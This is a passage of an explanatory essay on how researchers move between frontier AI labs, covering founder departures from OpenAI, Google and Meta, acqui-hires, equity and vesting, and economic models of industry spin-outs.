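# How people move between frontier AI labs: founders, hiring and acqui-hires

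## What frontier AI labs are and why a few people matter to them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Only a handful exist. People who had left one lab, most often OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), founded or staffed most of the others. Researchers still resign to join a competitor or start a company, and sometimes a larger firm makes a deal that brings over a whole team. These people take what they know with them, so their moves affect competition between the labs, secrecy, and whether the labs could coordinate on safety.

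At the end of 2026, five companies are usually counted as frontier AI labs. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of OpenAI's commercial company through a restructuring in 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the foundation's interest at the end of 2025. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, though newer funding rounds may have diluted both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported holdings of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta runs its lab in-house. The fifth, xAI, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX,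 as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. Some people would also include Microsoft's own model-building group, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

Anthropic's seven co-founders all once worked at OpenAI, and they now hold most of the shareholder vote in a rival that investors valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A company whose initial members are the seven co-founders holds that share. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but have no votes. A separate body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic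 Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Why experience is scarce

To train a model, a lab feeds a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly after each batch, so that its predictions improve. A full-scale training run uses thousands of chips at once. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a review of the risks in the prospectus, reports that Anthropic told investors a run may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with no guarantee of success. Runs this expensive can't be done for practice, so people learn to manage them by working on a real one, and very few organisations carry them out.

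During training, engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's predictions are and that should fall fairly steadily. Sometimes it jumps instead. The cause may be a faulty chip, a stretch of strange data, adjustments to the model that are too large for that stage of training, or rounding errors that have built up over thousands of steps, and the loss curve can look much the same in each case. The team can go back to a copy of the model saved before the jump and skip some of the data, make the adjustments smaller, or do nothing, since some jumps go away by themselves. A wrong guess ties up the whole cluster of chips, and someone who has dealt with twenty of these jumps will probably guess better than someone who has only read about them.

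This kind of know-how, which people gain from experience and never fully write down, is called tacit knowledge. Much of it is knowing which ideas looked good in small experiments and then failed at scale. Labs publish few of their failures, so a newcomer has to repeat the failed experiments or hire someone who remembers them. The Interconnects essay *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* advises managers to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them. It adds that much of the useful work is unglamorous, especially work on data. Such work rarely makes a researcher famous, and outsiders can easily miss who did it.

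The same essay warns against separating the engineers from the people who train the models, because the engineers have to build tools for the next generation of model and can't do so without talking to researchers. Some of the knowledge is therefore shared across a group, and it is hard to find one person who has all of it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* similarly says that research programmes rely on trust and institutional knowledge, and that frequent exits interrupt projects and unsettle those who stay. Anthropic seems to agree. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, it told investors that it is unusual in the industry for a company to keep its whole founding team, and it listed senior departures among the things that could damage its culture.

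Frontier labs spend so much on computing that small differences in judgement can cost or save millions of dollars. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. A researcher whose decisions saved one percent of the 2025 bill would have saved $73 million. The company had only about 5,300 employees in all roles at the end of September 2026, so the group that decides how to spend the computing budget is small relative to that budget.

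Outsiders do catch up, so there is a reasonable case against making too much of this. In *Are AGI labs building up important intangibles*, an older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one answer cites EleutherAI, a group of "talented amateurs" with little money that still trained fairly large language models, and concludes that experience is not totally crucial. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two stronger examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), several other labs followed.

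These cases count for something, but I don't think they count equally. EleutherAI's largest model was a small fraction of the size of Google's largest at the time, and the person who gave the example also guessed that established labs would gain a bigger advantage as the technology became more complicated. The o1 case is hard to interpret because Epoch AI lists researchers changing labs as one of the possible ways know-how spreads, along with gossip and reconstruction from public information. If rivals catch up partly by hiring each other's staff, the speed at which they catch up is no evidence that the staff don't matter.

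Experience can also be valuable without being irreplaceable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, from Epoch AI's figures, that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, and that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A lead of a few months therefore covers much of the time when a model earns its money, so a person who can save a lab two months is worth a great deal, even if the lab would have got there without them.

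Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki Data, a British data firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. This is the nearest thing to a head count, though Zeki worked from public information and may have missed some people. It also covers more than the group that matters most, the people with the experience to train and improve a frontier model, which Nolan describes as relatively small. Most of the 20,900 have presumably never been in charge of a large training run.

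### Four ways to change labs

A member of this pool can move in four ways.

1. Resigning to join a rival. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.
2. Resigning to found a company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, as Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* recounts. A company like this, which former employees start in the same industry and in which the old employer has no ownership, is a spin-out.
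3. Moving when another firm buys the employer. The staff of xAI came under SpaceX in this way. Where the buyer mainly wants the staff, the purchase is an acqui-hire.
4. Moving through a license-and-hire deal, in which a large firm pays to license a startup's technology and hires its leaders but does not buy the company. Google made such a deal with the chatbot startup Character.AI in 2024. The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies* (2026) groups it with the deals that brought in leaders from two other startups, Inflection and Adept.

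One person can make several of these moves. Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He left in 2021 to found Character.AI, after Google had been slow to release products that used the technology. The 2024 deal took him back to Google, where he co-led the development of its Gemini models. It valued his startup at $2.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. In June 2026 he resigned again and joined OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture. Founders also return to their former employers. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup she had co-founded with Mira Murati, and within days Axios relayed a report that she would rejoin OpenAI.

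The routes differ in who decides and who gets paid. When a researcher resigns, the researcher decides and the old employer receives nothing. In a purchase, the company's owners decide and collect the price, and the staff get a new employer unless they quit. A license-and-hire deal is between the two, because the startup receives a fee and continues to exist, but without its leaders.

### What researchers own and what they owe

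Labs pay researchers partly in ownership. A share is a unit of ownership in a company. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so it is worth having only if the share price rises above that. If the set price is $10 and the share trades at $83, the holder gains $73 per share. Many companies also grant restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares once they meet certain conditions.

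Employees usually earn their promised shares or options over time, on a schedule called vesting. Suppose a lab promises a researcher 4,800 shares over four years, with a quarter arriving on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly portions. A researcher who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. One who leaves after thirty months keeps 3,000 shares and gives up 1,800, and a rival that wants to hire this person will often have to make up for the lost shares.

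The holdings of Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, illustrate how much equity a senior employee can have. Rao joined in April 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a separate article on insiders' holdings, lists 153,960 shares he owned before the listing and 7,843,940 options he could exercise by late November 2026, as well as 1.5 million options in a trust he controls. At the listing price of $83, the shares were worth about $12.8 million. The exercisable options covered shares worth about $651 million, before subtracting what he must pay to exercise them. Employees have few chances to turn such holdings into cash before a company lists.

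Employers also limit what people may do after leaving. A non-compete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-competes, but trade secret law still applies there. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, such as the exact settings of a training run or a record of failed experiments. But researchers who return every file still remember roughly what did not work. Apple is now suing OpenAI and alleges, according to Axios, that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

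The chip industry went through something similar two generations earlier. In 1957, eight engineers and scientists left William Shockley's laboratory in California and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Within a dozen years, people from Fairchild had founded competitors including Intel, AMD and several smaller chip makers, much as people from OpenAI have founded competing AI labs.

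## Labs founded by people who left other labs

OpenAI recruited some of its first researchers from Google, so the lineage of the frontier labs goes back further than OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known AI lab, the year before. Altman suggested a kind of Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

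These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit over OpenAI's mission. They are better evidence of motive than the founders' public statements because the two men were writing to each other. However, each side in the lawsuit published the emails that helped its case.

OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015 with eleven founders. The most prized was Ilya Sutskever, who left Google's research group, Google Brain, to lead the new lab's research. Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe, and several of the others were young academics who had interned at Google or DeepMind. Labs were already bidding for researchers, seven years before ChatGPT. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team a large counter-offer, and asked whether Musk would mind raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months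 later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Donors had pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived. Musk left the board in February 2018. The public explanation was a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was developing its own AI. The emails also show a fight over control, in which Musk had asked for a majority stake and later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. By August 2024, only Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba remained of the eleven founders. According to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion and accepted $1.25 trillion in November, with the first $11 billion of the round received.

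### Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google Brain in 2016 and rose to vice-president of research. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and his sister Daniela started Anthropic with five colleagues: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Brown was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Kaplan and McCandlish had worked on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The group therefore left with a good idea of what bigger models would be able to do, which many researchers still doubted.

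Amodei has said that Anthropic's founders trusted one another, expected models to keep improving with scale, and wanted concern for safety to shape a whole company. He considers it unproductive to stay in an organisation and argue against someone else's vision. Press accounts put more weight on Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 and the commercial turn that came with it. In a 2024 interview, Amodei denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason they left. The two accounts overlap more than his denial suggests, because disagreements about how carefully to release models are partly about commercial pressure.

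Anthropic's first funding came from people who shared its founders' worries about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led a $124 million round in 2021. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round, months before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at its listing in November 2026, a record, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026), a repost of CNBC's coverage. Its revenue for the first nine months of that year was $33.24 billion. Anthropic is now valued at more than OpenAI, the company its founders left.

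All seven of Anthropic's founders still work there. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei is chief executive, Daniela Amodei is president, and Chris Olah is head of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million and kept shares worth just under $20 billion at the listing price. The founders also decide how to vote their special share, with one vote each.

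The near-equal split of shares may have helped keep Anthropic's founders together, since nobody had a much larger stake to resent. But the company's success probably helped too. A founder whose shares gain value every year has little reason to leave, so Anthropic is weak evidence that equal shares hold a founding team together.

### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people. Seven of the eleven had worked at Google or DeepMind, and only two, Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic, had worked at OpenAI. Babuschkin had also worked at DeepMind. People usually count xAI as an OpenAI offshoot because Musk co-founded both, but its founding researchers had closer ties to Google.

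Musk said xAI would try to understand the true nature of the universe, and complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company. In March 2023 he registered xAI and also signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Critics pointed out the timing and suspected that he wanted time to catch up. His earlier attempt to take control of OpenAI is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

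xAI raised money easily, including $20 billion in one round in January 2026. SpaceX took it over in February in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to DoNews' *xAI*, a running page of Chinese headlines about the lab. Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* puts xAI's own valuation at around $250 billion.

By then the founders were leaving. Kosic had returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Babuschkin and Christian Szegedy left in 2025. The remaining eight left between January and March 2026. Greg Yang left first, citing Lyme disease. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within 48 hours of each other in February. Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining (the long first stage of training), left in the last week of March, and Ross Nordeen, who ran operations for Musk, left a few days later.

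Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding from the foundations. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) attributes the departures to the restructuring after the merger, which changed reporting lines and reduced the company's independence. These explanations are hard to separate, since Musk ordered the restructuring because he thought the company was badly built. Yang's case also suggests that the eight departures in three months may not all have the same cause.

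Musk has partly replaced the founders by buying another company. In March, xAI hired two senior leaders from Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. In August, SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report that Musk told his new staff xAI had "fallen behind" and that he expected them to help it catch up.

xAI stopped being a separate company in May 2026, and its successor has kept shrinking in places. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* describes the dismissal of about 60 people who had worked on its image and video generator. Of the twelve founders, only Musk remains.

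### Safe Superintelligence, and Meta's attempt to buy it

Sutskever sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and within days he signed a staff letter asking for Altman's return. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and in June founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple.

Sutskever said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build AI safely and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological clash in which he wanted a nonprofit that developed its models slowly and safely, while Altman wanted a profit-making company. But in testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the board accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, a complaint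 someone could make regardless of their views on nonprofits.

SSI raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested a further sum, which neither company disclosed. In *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, Dina (2026) quotes SSI as saying the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and notes that SSI had no product or revenue.

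Globes estimates that SSI has raised $7 billion in total, while Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion. Both put Nvidia's share at about $5 billion, and Globes expects much of that to return to Nvidia when SSI buys its processors. SSI has a little over 50 employees, so its valuation is roughly $600 million per employee.

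SSI had no product, so its valuation rested mostly on its people. In the first half of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached Sutskever about acquiring SSI and then about hiring him. Sutskever refused both. Zuckerberg then turned to Gross, SSI's chief executive, who left for Meta at the end of June. According to press reports at the time, Meta also took a stake in the venture fund that Gross ran with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, who joined Meta as well.

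Sutskever became chief executive, with Levy as president, and told staff and investors that SSI had the computing power and the team it needed. Meta got Gross without paying SSI's investors anything, but it didn't get the founder it had wanted most. Gross had been the founders' fundraiser and organiser, but his departure evidently didn't stop SSI from raising money, since Nvidia invested a year later.

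Two of SSI's three founders remain at the company. In late August 2026, Globes cited Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, as saying that its first model would appear within days. The claims about what the model could do came from unnamed experts and a social media post, and are best read as rumour.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and, for a few days while the board was trying to replace Altman, its interim chief executive. She resigned in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. In February 2025 she launched Thinking Machines Lab with five co-founders who had all worked at OpenAI: Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Schulman, one of OpenAI's eleven founders, had spent about six months at Anthropic in between. Around two thirds of the first team of about thirty were former OpenAI employees.

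In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia and its competitor AMD. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) calls it the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial fundraising) in Silicon Valley's history. In October the company released its first product, Tinker, which lets developers fine-tune an existing model, or train it a little further so that it does one kind of task well.

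That same month Tulloch left for Meta, where he had worked for about a decade before joining OpenAI. Thinking Machines said he left for personal reasons. Meta had been trying for months to hire the lab's staff, at a time when Meta's largest offers were reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The larger loss came on Wednesday 14 January 2026, when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product business, announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, were returning to OpenAI. The two companies disagree about the departure of Zoph, who had been Murati's chief technology officer. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Simo told OpenAI staff, in a memo that Bloomberg obtained, that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo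 added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. If so, talks with OpenAI had begun well before the Monday conversation with Murati. Private negotiations with a new employer aren't unusual and don't show that Zoph did anything unethical, but they make it easier to see why Murati might have been angry. Neither company has published evidence that establishes what the alleged conduct was. Murati gave Zoph's job to Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta.

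A day later, reports said that Lia Guy was also leaving for OpenAI and that Ian O'Connell was leaving too. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person mentioned frustration over the lack of a clear product direction, but said the company had recently dealt with it. At OpenAI, Zoph would report to Simo rather than to the head of research, and Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. This is slight evidence that the three wanted to work closer to products.

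The former researcher also suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage Murati's fundraising, since investors dislike it when founders leave. In late 2025, Thinking Machines had been discussing a round at a valuation of $50 billion. The next serious reports, in September 2026, gave a lower figure. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* mentions at least $40 billion before the new money, with the venture firm Accel in talks to lead. If the departures had hurt fundraising, one would expect this kind of delay and a lower valuation. However, that autumn OpenAI also had to accept less than it first asked for, so a cooler market could explain part of the drop.

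Weng left in the summer of 2026. According to Axios, she said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused role. She was reportedly joining OpenAI to research recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and only Murati and Schulman remained of the original six. By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

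Investors still seem willing to pay more than three times the 2025 price for Thinking Machines Lab. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) describes a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation, which the company expected to close in November, though neither it nor Accel would comment. One possible reason is that Thinking Machines now makes its own models. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* covers the second generation, which the company trained for long software-writing tasks and planned to release for anyone to download.

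Another possible reason is that Nvidia would supply about half of the round (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Nvidia gains when a lab buys more chips, so it has less reason than other investors to worry about who has left. That makes the $40 billion weaker evidence of confidence in the remaining team than it looks.

### Perplexity, Periodic Labs and the newer offshoots

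Some people left OpenAI to do something it wasn't doing. Aravind Srinivas had been a research scientist there for about a year when he co-founded Perplexity in 2022 with Denis Yarats, formerly of Meta, and two others. Perplexity sells a search engine that answers questions in prose and cites web pages. It relies heavily on models from the larger labs, so it is both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. Investors valued it at $20 billion in September 2025.

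Liam Fedus, who ran post-training at OpenAI, left in March 2025 to apply AI to physics and chemistry. He founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials researcher from Google DeepMind. The company raised $300 million that September to build laboratories where AI systems propose experiments and robots carry them out.

More recently, Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, and two co-founders have had success with a model that produces no text. Their company, TypeSafe AI, sells probabilities that other software can act on. It raised $870 million at a $7.5 billion valuation, according to UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at $7.5 bln valuation*. None of these companies set out to build a better ChatGPT, so they are poor examples of rivals splitting off from a parent.

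### The Google and Meta lineages

OpenAI is the most common last employer among the founders of the best-known labs. But Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Brown, Olah, Zoph, Metz and Fedus had all worked at Google before OpenAI, and nearly every company in the table below had at least one founder who had spent time at Google or DeepMind. The table gives each company's latest known status, with a date where the information may be out of date.

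| Company | Founders and earlier employers | Founded | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, Musk, Brockman (Stripe), Sutskever (Google) and seven others | 2015 | Valued at $1.25 trillion; three founders still there in August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Seven people from OpenAI | 2021 | Public company; all seven still there |
| Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan (DeepMind), Reid Hoffman (investor) | 2022 | Suleyman and Simonyan went to Microsoft in 2024 |
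| Perplexity | Srinivas (OpenAI), Yarats (Meta) and two others | 2022 | Valued at $20 billion in September 2025 |
| xAI | Musk and eleven others, seven of them with time at Google or DeepMind | 2023 | Part of SpaceX; only Musk still there |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch (DeepMind), Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix (Meta) | 2023 | Independent; valued at €11.7 billion in September 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and Levy (OpenAI), Gross (investor) | 2024 | Valued at $32 billion; two of three still there |
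| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (DeepMind) | 2024 | Valued at $8 billion in October 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati and five others from OpenAI | 2025 | Raising money at $40 billion; two of six still there in July 2026 |
| Periodic Labs | Fedus (OpenAI), Cubuk (DeepMind) | 2025 | Raised $300 million in September 2025 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) and others | 2025 | Raised about $1 billion in March 2026 |
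| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (DeepMind) | 2026 | Valued at $5.1 billion |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals (Google) | 2026 | Raised $1.2 billion; 43 staff in December 2026 |

After co-founding DeepMind, Suleyman started a second AI company, Inflection, which built a chatbot meant to offer supportive companionship. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired him and most of the staff. Mistral has lasted longer as an independent company. Its founders, three French researchers who had known one another as students, wanted a European lab that published its models for others to use. According to Nolan, Mistral and Anthropic have gained the most from DeepMind's shrinking share of research hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

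Several people who left DeepMind and Meta disagreed with their employers about how to do research. Silver spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind, where he led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He thinks AI should learn mainly from its own experience, as AlphaGo's successors did by playing against themselves, and less from human-written text. His lab, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its seed round to try this. Antonoglou, who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, later founded Reflection AI with Laskin.

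LeCun spent twelve years at Meta and built its research lab. He left at the end of 2025, after Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work around a new group that built large language models, which LeCun regards as a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. That disagreement gave him a reason to leave that a pay rise would not have removed. His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, systems that learn to predict how a physical situation will develop.

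The biggest departure from Google came on 5 August 2026, when Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-founder of Google Brain, left after 27 years. He started Discovery Loop with Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals to automate the cycle of proposing hypotheses, running experiments and learning from the results. On the same day, Alphabet announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, would give up day-to-day control of the lab. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that the main version of Google's newest Gemini model was already late. Dean's stated reason for leaving was enthusiasm for the new idea, though the timing could suggest that he was escaping a struggling project. The founders had worked together for between 14 and 30 years, so they would not have needed a crisis to start a company together late in their careers.

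NDTV's *Google Legend Jeff Dean's 'Insane' Pitch Deck Goes Viral* (2026) describes some of the slides Dean published from his pitch to investors. Google's history of producing startup founders had become a selling point, and Dean said he had enjoyed listing the people from the four founders' teams who had gone on to start companies.

On 2 December Discovery Loop said it had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and more than 200 individuals invested, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. LeCun was one of those individuals, although he runs a new lab of his own.

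The company did not say what valuation the investors had agreed to. In September it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion, weeks after seeking one of about $10 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. The lead investors in December were the same two firms the company named in August, so the announcement probably concerns the earlier round, at the lower valuation. Dean claims that each member of his team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but he has published no figures to support this.

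Alphabet invested in the round and supplies Discovery Loop's cloud computing. Discovery Loop is therefore not strictly a spin-out, since the founders' old employer owns part of it. Google is in a similar position with Anthropic, which several former Google researchers founded after working at OpenAI and in which Google later invested. An employer that can't keep its researchers can still buy shares in their companies, and if Discovery Loop does well, Google will recover some of what it lost when they left.

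Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 research labs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. If the count includes both SSI and Thinking Machines, those two raised about $10 billion of the total, and the other 27 labs raised about $13 billion.

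## What shared origins do to competition between labs

In many innovative industries, a fifth or more of new firms are spin-outs, and they usually do better than other startups. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) brings together studies of cars, tyres, lasers, semiconductors and other industries, and finds patterns that recur in most of them. Successful firms produce more spin-outs than unsuccessful ones, and those spin-outs tend to be more successful. Spin-outs are also more common around the time another company buys the parent firm or a new chief executive arrives. In several industries, a firm becomes more likely to produce a spin-out until it is about 14 years old, and less likely after that.

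Older theories attributed these departures to what employees knew. An employee might make a discovery and keep it from an employer who wouldn't pay enough for it, or might learn how to run such a business. Klepper and Thompson read the histories of leading spin-outs and mostly found disagreements about strategy. Ransom Olds had given up control of his car company to an investor with little experience of manufacturing. They clashed over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and by 1904 Olds had left and founded a competitor called Reo. Two years later his former head of sales and chief engineer also left the original company, after the owners withdrew support for a car the two had proposed. At Fairchild, two groups left in 1961 because the head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of the integrated circuit.

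### The disagreement model

Klepper and Thompson turned these stories into a mathematical model. It treats a firm's strategy as a dial that the managers can set to any number, *x*. There is one best setting, θ, which nobody knows. The value of the firm is

*A* − (θ − *x*)²

where *A* is what the firm would be worth at the best setting. Because the error is squared, a setting that is twice as far off costs four times as much.

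The managers start with the same guess about θ. In each period, every manager receives new, imperfect information, shares it with the others, and revises their guess. The firm then sets the dial to an average of the managers' preferred settings, giving more weight to managers with more influence. A manager whose preferred setting differs from the firm's by Δ believes the firm is losing Δ² in value. If starting a new company costs *k*, the manager leaves as soon as Δ² reaches *k*.

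Suppose five managers have equal influence. Four think the best setting is 2 and the fifth thinks it is 7, so the firm chooses the average, 3. The fifth manager is 4 away from that choice and believes it causes a loss of 16, the square of the distance. If starting a new company costs 10, this manager leaves. With 60% of the influence instead of 20%, the same manager would have moved the setting to 5, reducing the perceived loss to 4, and would stay.

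Managers who share everything they know, and agree on how reliable it is, will eventually agree on strategy. To explain why a disagreement would last, Klepper and Thompson assume in their model that one manager at some firms has better information than the others, who don't realise it. The better-informed manager gives their own information more weight, while the others weight everyone's equally.

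In Klepper and Thompson's model, disagreements within a firm lead to spin-outs, which explains most of the patterns. Young firms have few disagreements because nobody has learned much yet, and in old firms everyone has learned enough to hold similar views, so spin-outs are most likely at middle-aged firms. A takeover reduces the existing managers' influence, which widens the gap between what they want and what the firm does. Firms that employ an unusually well-informed manager also do better on average, even if they underuse that person, so good firms produce more spin-outs. The model also predicts that spin-outs outperform their parents, but Klepper and Thompson admit that this is "virtually built into the model", since the person with the better ideas is now in charge.

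Klepper and Thompson left competition between the parent firm and its spinoff out of their model to keep the problem manageable. The model might explain why Anthropic exists, but it doesn't cover how Anthropic affected OpenAI.

### How well the model fits Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's history fits the spin-out model well. Dario Amodei was a senior manager, as founders of spin-outs often are, and his remark that it is unproductive to argue against someone else's vision is close to the reason founders leave in the model. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI looks a little like the changes of ownership that come before many spin-outs, although Microsoft did not take control. OpenAI was only about five years old when the group left, much younger than the age at which spin-outs usually peak, but AI labs may develop faster than car makers did.

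The model fits the subject of the disagreement less well, because it assumes that all the managers want to maximize the firm's value and disagree only about how to do it. Anthropic's founders believed in scale, but so did OpenAI, which had paid for GPT-3 and went on to train much larger models. The founders wanted a company in which concern for safety shaped everything. Someone who would give up some of the firm's value for more caution has a different goal from their colleagues, and sharing more information won't change that.

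The model also implies that a firm does worse before a spin-out, because it has been following misleading information. OpenAI showed no obvious decline, and it released ChatGPT two years after the group left. Noam Shazeer's departure from Google fits the model better, since Google had the technology he wanted to use but was slow to turn it into products. *Jewels in the crown*, a study of employees who become entrepreneurs, argues more broadly that existing theories of spin-outs do not always fit the evidence. One of its examples is Walt Disney, who did not leave his employer to pursue a project that already existed there.

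### What spin-outs inherit

Much better data exist for disk drive makers than for AI labs. In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) studied the makers of hard disk drives from 1977 to 1997, including 40 spin-outs among 153 new entrants. They scored a firm's technology by how much data its drives stored per square inch, compared with the best drive of the same size on the market. They scored its market know-how by how often it was among the first to sell drives in a new size.

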